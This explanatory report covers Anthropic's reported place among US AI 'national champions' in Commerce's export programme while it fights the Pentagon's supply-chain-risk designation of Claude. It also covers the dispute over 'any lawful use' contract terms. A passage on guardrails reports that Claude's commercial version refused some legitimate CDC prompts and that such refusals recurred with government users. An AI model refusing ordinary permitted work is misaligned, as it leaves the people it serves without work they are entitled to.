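# Anthropic's place among the US AI "national champions" during its legal fight with the Pentagon

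## The November 2026 report and the background to it

On Sunday 15 November 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that US President Donald Trump's administration planned to name more than two dozen American companies as artificial intelligence "national champions" and help them sell abroad. The newspaper named five: Nvidia, which designs the chips that run most advanced AI systems; Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computing power; and OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop AI models. Anthropic was then in court against another part of the administration, the Department of Defense (the Pentagon). In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic's Claude models a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. It had also ordered Claude removed from its own systems.

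Yoko Kubota and Amrith Ramkumar wrote the *Journal*'s report, citing unnamed people familiar with the plans. Stan (2026) relayed the details in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* for the technology site The Next Web. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would make the announcement, possibly within a week, though the timing could still change. Commerce would bundle American chips, models and other products to make them easier for foreign governments and companies to buy, in the hope that buyers would choose them over Chinese technology. According to Stan, Chinese state media said in October that Beijing had cleared the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax to take their models overseas.

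Other outlets repeated the story within a day but added no second source for the names. A short Reuters item in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump to name dozen AI firms as 'national champions'*, listed the same five companies and noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. (The "dozen" in the headline is a mistake for the "more than two dozen" in the text.) *特朗普政府拟推出AI“国家冠军”计划* (2026), from the Chinese finance portal 金融界, added some detail from the Commerce Department's website for the programme. Chosen firms could expect quicker export licences, official help in foreign markets and a chance of federal financing. Only the names were new on 15 November. The portal noted that the government had announced the rest about a year earlier, without saying which companies would benefit.

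On the morning of Monday 16 November, the programme was official and public, but Anthropic's place in it had been reported by only one newspaper, citing unnamed people. Commerce announced its first selections later that day. It had chosen 33 export packages, each put together by several companies, according to the Chinese newswire report 财联社's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). That figure is not comparable with the *Journal*'s, which counted companies rather than packages.

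Nvidia drew most of the attention at first. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on the Thursday before the report, and the *Journal* read the plan as evidence that the administration was pressing ahead with its technology strategy despite the turmoil at Nvidia. Anthropic's inclusion was surprising because the government had made a formal finding against the product it now reportedly meant to promote, whereas Nvidia's immediate trouble was a scandal about one executive.

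That finding had already survived one challenge in September, when the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) presented the ruling as a victory for Trump as well. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk of the kind the law covers. The quotation comes from *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the opinion on Bot Mutiny, a small news site.

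Anthropic then asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by all the court's active judges (*en banc*). In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even where nobody has shown "hostility or bad motive". The company also warns more broadly that American firms now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had still not decided on the petition on 20 November, when Morse (2026) reviewed the case for the legal publication Lawfare in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*.

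The case was still open when the *Journal* published, but the government was ahead. Anthropic had done better in California, where a federal court ruled against a parallel designation the Pentagon had made under a different statute.

### The company and the two departments

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021, and one of them, Dario Amodei, runs it. Its main product is Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and work through long tasks. Anthropic's contracts limit what customers may do with Claude. The company had loosened those terms for national security work, but it kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". The Pentagon wanted a clause letting it use Claude for every lawful purpose, and the dispute began when Anthropic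 refused.

Pete Hegseth heads the Pentagon as Secretary of War. The administration calls the department the Department of War, as do recent court papers. The exclusion that the Washington court upheld applies to the Pentagon's information systems, whether the department or a contractor brings Claude into them.

Lutnick's Commerce Department, by contrast, promotes American business. One of its agencies, the International Trade Administration, runs the export programme alongside older services such as the Advocacy Center, which backs American bidders for foreign government contracts. When the agency invited companies to apply to the programme, its head, William Kimmitt, said in an agency statement that the aim was to see the world's next AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values". The programme was called the American AI Exports Program until autumn 2026, when Commerce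 changed "AI" in the name to "SI", for "Super Intelligence".

Commerce also restricts technology, and in June 2026 it limited the release of two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Late that month Lutnick, the official who was to unveil the national champions, opened Mythos to companies and government agencies. *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". By early September he was describing Anthropic as "back on the right side" with the administration. *Lutnick* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article, called the remark a sign of a remarkable turnaround.

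Trump chose both secretaries and can dismiss them, but Congress has given each department its own statutes, budget and duties. Two departments can deal with the same company for years without agreeing about it. The events of 2026 are easier to follow if the departments are treated as separate actors. In dealing with Anthropic, Commerce decided what the company could release or sell, and the Pentagon decided what the military would run on its own computers.

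### What a national champion is

The term "national champion" comes from industrial policy, in which a government tries to shape which industries grow at home. It means a company that a government singles out for support against foreign rivals. The support may be subsidies, public orders, cheap credit, protection from imports or diplomatic help with sales. Supporters argue that some industries need so much capital, or matter so much to national security, that a country cannot leave them to the market while foreign firms dominate. Critics answer that officials choose companies badly, and that a firm with government backing has less reason to improve.

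France tried to build a national champion in computers. In the mid-1960s the American company General Electric took control of the leading French computer maker, Machines Bull, and the US government held up the sale of powerful American computers to the French nuclear programme. Charles de Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul. The state encouraged several smaller French firms to merge into the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique and supported the new company with subsidies and orders. The company never came close to matching IBM, and ten years later it merged with the American-controlled Honeywell-Bull.

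The Trump administration had moved in this direction before November 2026, mostly by taking stakes in companies. In 2025 it acquired part of the chipmaker Intel. It also arranged a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a holding with special rights, when Japan's Nippon Steel took over the company. The Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which mines rare earths. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, defended such stakes as unique cases in which taxpayers should gain from the support they give. CoinCentral's *Trump Administration Rules Out Nvidia Stake Following $11B Intel Deal* reported that some analysts warned Washington was creating "national champions" like those in China and Europe, and with them moral hazard, the temptation to take risks when somebody else will cover the loss. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent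 ruled out a stake in Nvidia at the time, citing its strong finances.

A little over a year later Nvidia led the *Journal*'s list of champions, which suggests how much the term had broadened. The plan the *Journal* reported was to help companies with foreign sales, and accounts of it mention no government stake. It also did not pick one firm per industry, as France had done. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and so do Amazon and Microsoft. An administration that backs all four is supporting American suppliers as a group against Chinese ones, without intervening in the competition among them. Being one of more than two dozen champions is a much weaker distinction than the one the French state gave its computer maker.

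The label was also grander than Commerce's own wording. In July, the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) referred to "U.S. Government-supported export packages".

### Timeline, July 2025 to November 2026

- 23 July 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack". It gives Commerce 90 days to set up a programme, according to the law firm note Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*.
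- 21 October 2025: Commerce announces the American AI Exports Program, an entry in the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases*.
- January 2026: Hegseth directs the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- 24 to 26 February 2026: Hegseth meets Amodei and demands that Anthropic accept the term by 27 February. Anthropic refuses a day before the deadline.
- 3 to 6 March 2026: Hegseth formally determines that the use of Claude in Pentagon systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's Chief Information Officer orders Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, Bot Mutiny reports.
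- 1 April to 30 June 2026: Groups of companies apply to the export programme. On 6 July the International Trade Administration puts the number of applications at 78.
- Late June 2026: Lutnick allows companies and agencies to use Mythos after the block on its release.
- 2 September 2026: Lutnick says that Anthropic is "back on the right side".
- 25 September 2026: The appeals court in Washington upholds the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, with Judges Katsas and Rao in the majority and Judge Henderson dissenting.
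- 13 October 2026: Anthropic petitions for a rehearing.
- 15 November 2026: The *Wall Street Journal* reports the plan to name national champions, Anthropic among them.
- 16 November 2026: Commerce announces the first 33 export packages. It sets 30 November as the day on which companies can begin to apply with proposals for specific foreign opportunities, according to 财联社.
- 20 November 2026: Anthropic's petition is still pending, Morse writes.

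## How the export programme chooses and supports packages

The export programme began with *Executive Order 14320*, which Trump signed on 23 July 2025. Its stated aims were to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on AI "developed by our adversaries". Trump told the Secretary of Commerce to set up the programme in consultation with the Secretary of State and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Commerce would invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages, which include everything a buyer needs to run AI, from chips to finished applications. The packages it chose would get priority access to federal financing. The administration published its AI Action Plan the same day. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the plan treated exports as one part of a policy that also covered building AI infrastructure at home.

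Commerce launched the programme on 21 October, the last day Trump had allowed, but had not yet set rules for applicants. A week later the International Trade Administration (2025) published a request for information, which US agencies commonly use to collect opinions before settling the details. Anyone could comment on any aspect of the programme. The original deadline was 28 November, but the agency later extended it to 13 December.

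On 16 March 2026 Commerce said it would accept proposals starting 1 April. The International Trade Administration published the full terms on 10 April in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, as *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). The window closed on 30 June, after 90 days, the longest period the order allowed.

Commerce intended to check each of the 78 applications for completeness within 14 business days and to decide within another 60 days. On that schedule, a complete application filed on the last day would have received a decision by about 20 September. The first selections came about eight weeks later, on 16 November. Officials could ask for more information before treating an application as complete, which may explain part of the delay.

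The change from "AI" to "SI" went beyond the programme's name. EXIM, the government's export credit bank, lists the new term as "Super intelligence (SI), formerly Artificial intelligence (AI)", and by 2 October the Commerce office that receives proposals had become the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). The products have not changed, so the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) concerns advanced chips of the kind already on sale, not "superintelligence" in the usual sense of machines that far surpass people.

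### What a package must contain

Each application in the spring round had to cover five layers of technology:

1. hardware and infrastructure, such as chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking
2. data pipelines and labelling systems, which collect and prepare the data that models learn from
3. AI models and systems
4. security measures for those models and systems
5. applications for a particular use, such as education, healthcare, agriculture, finance or defence

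Anthropic's Claude models belong in the models layer, and one company may supply several layers. Commerce said it would interpret the layers "expansively" so that products that companies could deploy would qualify. A buyer does not have to take all five layers. For example, a foreign ministry could buy only the models and the security tools from a full package.

Commerce calls the groups in this round "pre-set" consortia. They are standing teams that apply without naming a buyer but must name at least one target country or region. Their packages form a menu that American officials can show to foreign governments and companies.

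Companies form an "on-demand" consortium in response to a specific export opportunity, and it needs to cover only the layers which that deal requires, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's website for the programme. Commerce set 30 November as the opening date for the on-demand round after postponing it in April. Applicants would have to respond to demand already identified in a foreign market, according to 财联社. This route looks easier for a model developer. If a foreign customer already has a data centre, the developer could seek support for the sale without first finding a chip supplier to join it.

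### Who may take part

A consortium needs no particular legal form, and Commerce set no minimum or maximum number of members. But it required the company supplying the largest share of each layer by value to be a member. If Anthropic supplied most of a package's models by value, it would have to join. A developer with a smaller share could supply models without joining.

The lead, or "anchor member" in the notice, submits the application and deals with Commerce. It must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States, no foreign parent and experience of selling abroad. Partners can be foreign, but Commerce bars any member, subcontractor or local partner that has its main place of business in a "country of concern" or is majority-owned from one. The category is set in US law and includes China. A company may join several consortia and play a different role in each.

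Commerce also applies nationality tests to hardware and models. It presumes that hardware is American enough if US content makes up at least 51 per cent of its value, though passing does not guarantee selection and failing does not rule a package out. For models, Americans must own and control at least 51 per cent of the company that holds the intellectual property, and no owner may come from a country of concern. A foreign open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, can still qualify if an American company deploys, secures and supports it, unless the model is Chinese.

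The notice also uses the phrase "National Champion Enterprises", but for foreign companies, which is almost the opposite of its meaning in the *Wall Street Journal*'s report. In exceptional cases Commerce may accept a package in which a foreign company provides the models or the largest share of the hardware, but only for sale in that company's home country. The Secretary of Commerce must first find that the arrangement serves the American national interest. Anthropic is an American company, so it could not be a National Champion Enterprise in this sense. An American company can obtain a place in a designated package under the notice, but no separate title of its own.

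### How Commerce decides, and whom it must consult

Once an application is eligible, the Secretary of Commerce decides whether the package is in the national interest. Under the notice, Commerce considers whether the package complies with the programme's rules and whether it could advance the goals of Trump's order. It also considers the package's "national security posture", which includes "export-control, end-use, end-user, cybersecurity, and other risk-mitigation considerations". Finally, it examines the cybersecurity design and how well that design fits American standards.

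Most of the items under national security posture concern who would buy the technology abroad, what they would use it for, and whether it could reach somebody the United States wants to keep it from. Applicants therefore had to identify products, destinations and users that might raise export control problems, and to describe how they would comply with the rules. Officials can consider more under the heading "other risk-mitigation considerations". However, no eligibility rule depends on whether an American agency has excluded a member's product from its own systems.

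Commerce does not score or rank applications and can accept any number of them. It committed to designating every package it finds to be in the national interest, and unsuccessful applicants may revise and resubmit their proposals. Designation therefore means that Commerce found a package acceptable and useful, not that it found the package better than its competitors.

Trump's order requires the commerce secretary to consult the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy when evaluating and selecting proposals. The notice repeats the list, with "War" in place of "Defense". Lutnick must therefore consult Hegseth on all proposed packages, including any that contain Claude.

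Neither document gives Hegseth or anyone else on the list a veto, and the International Trade Administration stated in July that the Secretary of Commerce would make the final decisions after hearing from the other agencies. It is also unclear how closely each department examines each package. For the detailed review, the notice provides for consultation "as appropriate to the issues presented", a qualification that does not appear in the order and would let Commerce involve the Pentagon more in some cases than in others.

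### What designation brings

The International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) described designated packages as "priority export offerings". Each receives "one or more" of the benefits on a list, and officials decide case by case whether giving a benefit is in the American interest, so two designated packages could get quite different amounts of help.

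Government advocacy is the most visible benefit. American officials can introduce a consortium to foreign officials, support its bid for a particular project and present its package at official events. A recommendation from the US government may help a company gain access to buyers such as foreign ministries and state-owned telecoms operators. But Commerce does not promise to advocate for a consortium in any specific way, and it can back another designated consortium, or a company outside the programme, for the same opportunity.

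The second benefit is earlier review of export licence applications. American companies need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of Commerce, before they can ship certain advanced technology to certain countries. The bureau may review applications linked to a designated package ahead of others, but the consortium must still satisfy the same export controls, and the bureau can still refuse a licence.

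Faster review became more valuable in November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau considers the risk of chips being diverted from these countries higher than normal. US-headquartered companies are exempt there if they meet reporting requirements. A consortium equipping an Indonesian company's data centre would need a licence, and could lose the sale if the wait were long. Nvidia probably gains more from faster review than Anthropic, since a customer can use Claude over the internet from a data centre that already has its chips.

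Commerce staff "help route and expedite financing requests to the right agencies", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Accelerating American AI across the world*, but the department does not lend the money itself. Trump's order lists what those agencies can provide. EXIM can make and guarantee loans. The International Development Finance Corporation can take equity stakes, co-finance projects, guarantee credit and insure investors against political risk. The Trade and Development Agency can pay for feasibility studies and technical assistance. A group of agencies under the Secretary of State coordinates the effort.

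Each agency still applies its own law and lending standards, so any of them can turn down a consortium that Commerce has designated. Elsewhere on the website, Commerce promises "priority access to federal financing", which sounds like more than the priority referrals in the notice. The programme may also have little money. *America's AI Exports Program*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, described its financial resources as modest and nowhere near enough to support the industry's expansion everywhere.

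Designation does not guarantee a licence or a loan, and foreign buyers can still choose other suppliers. Consortium members get no exemption from antitrust law, and the government does not refund the cost of applying. The notice also states that it does not oblige the United States to enter into any contract, so a company whose package Commerce promotes abroad has no claim to business from American agencies.

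### Doubts about the design

Many of the companies best able to assemble a full package already sell worldwide. While the application window was still open, the analysts Winter-Levy and Tawil asked in Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* what government support would add. They agreed with the programme's purpose, because China was pushing its own AI products in contested markets such as Southeast Asia and Latin America, and American firms could struggle to match the state backing those products received. But they warned that Washington might end up mostly "claiming credit for deals U.S. firms were going to close anyway".

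They proposed testing for additionality, meaning whether federal support changes the outcome. They pointed to South Korea, where the first project marketed under the programme was an AI data centre. South Korea is a close ally with an advanced technology industry, and American suppliers were already established there. A government worried about losing markets to China would have had stronger reasons to start with a country that might choose either side.

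Winter-Levy and Tawil traced the problem to the April notice. Commerce named no priority countries and left applicants to say which markets mattered. The department did not define the national interest, and it explained its four considerations in fewer than 70 words. Applicants had to state what federal help they wanted, but not what was preventing a sale without it. Winter-Levy and Tawil wanted Commerce to publish a list of priority markets. They also wanted it to require companies seeking help with a particular deal to identify the obstacle and explain how the programme would remove it.

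Just Security published the article after the notice came out, and Commerce does not appear to have answered it. The notice does partly meet the objection. Commerce said a proposal would generally have a stronger case if American involvement could "materially influence" a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. That is close to an additionality test, but it is only a preference. The same sentence allows Commerce to designate a package for any foreign market where doing so would advance the national interest, so a consortium could still win designation for a country where its members already sell well.

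*What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), published in August by the Berlin think tank GPPi, raised similar doubts. It observed that AI companies' global distribution seemed to be working largely well without the programme. Industry might benefit from the government's efforts without contributing, or the government might present ordinary sales as political victories.

Supporters reply that governments can do things for exporters that companies cannot. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* calls the programme a central pillar of Trump's AI policy and mentions that officials could discourage foreign governments from imposing burdensome regulation. The Institute for Progress also saw value in the government's diplomatic and regulatory powers, provided that Washington used them selectively. This is a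 good argument for helping with a sale held up by a foreign rule or a slow licence. It is a weaker argument for a standing menu of packages, because a pre-set consortium does not have to show that any particular sale faces an obstacle.

Government backing can also deter buyers. Many countries want American technology without appearing to depend on Washington, and Winter-Levy and Tawil feared that packages with a federal label would make this harder. They cited France, where the decision to host a national health data platform on Microsoft's cloud set off years of argument over whether the US government could access the data. France eventually moved the platform to a domestic supplier.

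The two analysts acknowledged that even a stricter test would leave Commerce with a difficult choice. Companies tend to pursue profitable deals without government help, so the deals that need it most are also the most likely to become expensive projects that bring little benefit.

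## What the Commerce Department announced and where Anthropic appears

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department designated its first 33 export packages, with more to follow. Nineteen companies lead them, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency IANS. Several companies lead more than one package. The leads include Microsoft, IBM, the security company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake.

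If each package came from one application, Commerce had approved about two in five of the 78 applications that the International Trade Administration counted in July. The other 45 may still succeed, since applicants can revise and resubmit their proposals.

The designated packages now form the programme's menu for foreign buyers. Before the announcement, the Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page on the programme's website described the menu as a set of "vetted, full-stack AI export packages". Some may be for sale worldwide and others only in one region or country.

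Salesforce, which sells business software, leads one of the 33 groups. *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* (Stan, 2026) describes a package that runs on Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud system, and uses Informatica's software to manage data. Customers use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, through a platform called Agentforce. The agents run on Salesforce's xGen models and on models from other developers. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it is the sort of established exporter that Winter-Levy and Tawil doubted would need federal help.

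### Anthropic's two places

Anthropic leads none of the 33 packages and, by one published count, is a named partner in two. One is a broad alliance led by AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips. Anthropic sells models and software built on them, so it presumably supplies Claude in both packages. Claude may not be the only model in either, because the programme's rules allow several developers to share the models layer.

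AMD and Anthropic also do business with each other outside the programme. In July Anthropic agreed to buy up to two gigawatts of computing capacity based on AMD's chips, measured by the electrical power the equipment draws, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). Buying chips for its own use is different from selling models to foreign governments, but the deal makes the partnership in the export programme less surprising.

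Applications opened about four weeks after the Pentagon declared Claude a supply chain risk, so unless AMD added Anthropic after applying, it knew about the Pentagon's finding when it put the company in its package. Commerce then designated the package with Anthropic in it.

The lead companies chose their partners, and Commerce judged the packages they proposed. Its decision on the AMD alliance covered a group of companies and their combined products, so it is weaker evidence of official support for Anthropic than choosing the company by name would have been.

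OpenAI has a stronger position on the list than Anthropic because it leads its own package and is included in others. As a lead, it can choose its partners and deal with Commerce directly, while Anthropic depends on other companies to do both. The table compares the two developers with Microsoft and AMD.

| Company | Among the five companies the *Journal* named | Role in the 33 packages |
|---|---|---|
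| Anthropic | Yes | Leads none; partner in two |
| OpenAI | Yes | Leads its own; partner in others |
| Microsoft | Yes | Leads at least one |
| AMD | No | Leads a broad alliance that includes Anthropic |

The *Journal* also named Nvidia and Amazon, but the Free Press Journal does not give their roles. AMD may still have been among the companies the newspaper did not name.

Anthropic appears to meet the basic conditions for a lead. It may be absent from the 19 leads because it never applied to lead a package, or because Commerce had not approved its application by 16 November. A model developer would have needed partners for chips and other hardware before it could apply in the spring round, which may have made joining someone else's package more attractive.

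Anthropic's two places out of 33 are a poor measure of its likely sales, because one package offered worldwide could bring in more business than several aimed at single countries. Anthropic can also keep selling Claude abroad without the programme.

### Claude in other companies' packages

Foreign buyers may also get Claude through packages that do not name Anthropic, because a lead can include Claude as a secondary model without making Anthropic a member.

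Claude could be one of the outside models in Salesforce's export package. In October 2025, Salesforce and Anthropic announced that Claude would be a preferred model in Agentforce for regulated industries such as finance and healthcare. But Stan does not say which outside models the package includes, and Salesforce could offer a different selection abroad.

Microsoft is another possible route, since it added Claude to Foundry, its cloud platform for building AI applications, in November 2025. Cloud companies also resell Claude within the United States. In *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026), Anthropic promised American government agencies a discount on Claude that would extend to purchases through cloud providers "in the coming months". That agreement does not cover foreign buyers, but it shows that a customer can use Claude without buying it from Anthropic.

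The count of two therefore includes only packages that name Anthropic as a partner, and Claude may be available in more. This distinction matters for judging the company's standing. If a lead offers Claude as one option on its cloud platform, Anthropic may earn money from the sale, but Commerce has not listed it as a member of that approved team.

### The announcement beside the newspaper report

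Commerce reportedly did not use the words "national champions" on 16 November. Armada (2026), a computing infrastructure company and one of the programme's leads, announced that day that it had become a "priority team leader". This title is more modest than the one in the *Journal*, and Anthropic does not have that role.

The *Journal* had reported more than two dozen champions, which does not match the announcement either, since Commerce's list has 19 leads. If "champion" meant a lead, the newspaper's figure was too high and Anthropic should not have been among its examples. If the word also covered partners, Anthropic qualifies, but so does every other named partner in the 33 packages. The total would then probably be well above two dozen, because each package had to cover five layers of technology.

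A third possibility is that the administration planned to name the champions separately. Three days after Commerce published its list, Stan still wrote that Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were "reportedly set to be named" national champions. But the article linked that statement to The Next Web's earlier story, which relied on the *Journal*, so it is not independent evidence that a second announcement was coming.

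The *Journal* was more likely describing the announcement Commerce made the next day, which closely matched the plan the *Journal* had reported. The phrase "national champions" may have come from the newspaper's sources or from an earlier version of the plan.

On the morning of 16 November, before Commerce published its list, EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026) reported only that Anthropic and three other companies "may also be included" with Nvidia. Commerce did include Anthropic, but as a partner in packages that other companies lead.

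## The contract terms Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on

The Pentagon was an Anthropic customer long before Commerce approved an export package that included the company. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other contractors' platforms. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into work across the department. Neither side disputes this history, which Judge Rita Lin set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

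The Pentagon's security agency had also vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting the clearance that let it support classified projects. Anthropic's usage restrictions were already in force. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington appeal, states that to the company's knowledge the Pentagon did not object to the restrictions when it began using Claude Gov.

Anthropic limits what Claude does partly through training, which makes the model tend to refuse certain requests. On the commercial version, Anthropic also runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's safeguards are more limited. They record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and they cannot change the model's behaviour. Customers also agree to a usage policy, which lists things they promise not to do.

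The Pentagon's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These two bans were only contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon objected both to the bans and to Anthropic's influence over the model through training. Much of the later argument is confusing because an answer to one objection does not necessarily answer the other.

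### "Any lawful use"

By Anthropic's account, the disagreement began in September 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wants to use this platform to give its three million military and civilian staff access to AI models. It asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two bans. From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

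On 9 January the Pentagon made its demand general policy. In an AI strategy memorandum signed that day, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (Department of War, 2026). The military, he wrote, needed models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not fully behave as people intend.

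The new term would make the law the only limit, whereas the old terms could also forbid things the law allowed. In practice, the Pentagon's own lawyers would usually be the first to judge what the law permitted.

By then the argument had become public. Reuters broke the story in January, as Amos Toh recalled in a Tech Policy Press discussion. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on 12 February. News reports quoted Hegseth saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The private emails were more polite. On 15 January Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals were based on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations.

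### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's main objection, made by Hegseth and Michael, was that the law sets the limits on military operations and executives of a software company should not add their own. In a memorandum of 2 March, which Lin quotes, Michael complained of terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied in February that the department was interested in mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News.

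The Pentagon's position is coherent even if it did not want to do either of these things and a ban on them should have made little difference to it. A military that lets one supplier rule out a lawful use has no obvious ground for refusing the next supplier, and it could end up with a different list of forbidden uses for every product. Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon along similar lines for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because this leaves the military uncertain about what it can rely on.

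In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. He concluded that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". On his account, a commander under attack who needed Claude for a prohibited use could proceed only if someone at Anthropic answered the call and agreed.

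Anthropic denies asking for an approval role. The two accounts may describe the same offer, since someone has to grant exceptions to a ban. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, and Michael may have heard a demand for a veto. His worry is reasonable, but it only concerns the two prohibited uses. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say over operations, and Amodei said he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed an operation.

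#### Guardrails and model weights

Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Bot Mutiny quotes him on the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they determine how it responds.

The best-documented case of Claude failing a government user came in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem. Lin found no sign that the CDC thought the limits malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas took such refusals more seriously, noting that restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government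 users asked more than once.

The CDC's experience supports part of Michael's concern. A model can refuse legitimate government work because of its training, even if its developer did not intend that. But an "any lawful use" clause would not have solved this. The clause removes a customer's promise not to do certain things, but a model trained to refuse a request will still refuse it. The government's lawyers later told Lin's court that the Pentagon feared secret changes to the model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", so Anthropic could not have removed that fear by signing.

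The idea that Anthropic might switch Claude off mid-battle has less support. The company submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A deployed model stays the same until someone replaces it. The Pentagon and the cloud providers, not Anthropic, test the replacement first.

Anthropic does have influence when the Pentagon replaces one model with a newer one, and Hegseth's strategy would increase it. In the January memorandum he ordered officials to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Each new Claude would reflect Anthropic's decisions about what the model should and should not do, and the Pentagon would have about a month to discover any that mattered. The Pentagon would therefore depend on Anthropic, though the effects would be slower than Michael described. It would depend in the same way on any supplier that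 trains its own models. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" AI models, whose inner workings the customer cannot inspect.

### Anthropic's argument

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave separate reasons for the two bans. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person, mainly because today's models were "simply not reliable enough". He wrote that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put American soldiers and civilians at risk. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and he supported partly autonomous weapons such as those in use in Ukraine. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

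In the D.C. Circuit opinion's example of what the ban covers, Claude identifies an object as a military target, decides that the conditions for attacking it are met, and launches the strike. If Claude mistakes a civilian lorry for a missile launcher, the later steps don't correct the mistake, because they rely on the same identification. An intelligence analyst who gets a bad summary from Claude can go back to the documents, but nobody checks Claude's identification in the autonomous strike before people die.

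The Pentagon could reply that it tests weapons before using them, and that permission to use Claude in this way would not oblige it to do so. It also knows more than Anthropic about what a weapon must be able to do, though Anthropic knows more about how Claude goes wrong. If reliability had been the only issue, the two sides might have agreed on a test that Claude had to pass before the ban lapsed, and Amodei's offer of joint research suggested such an approach.

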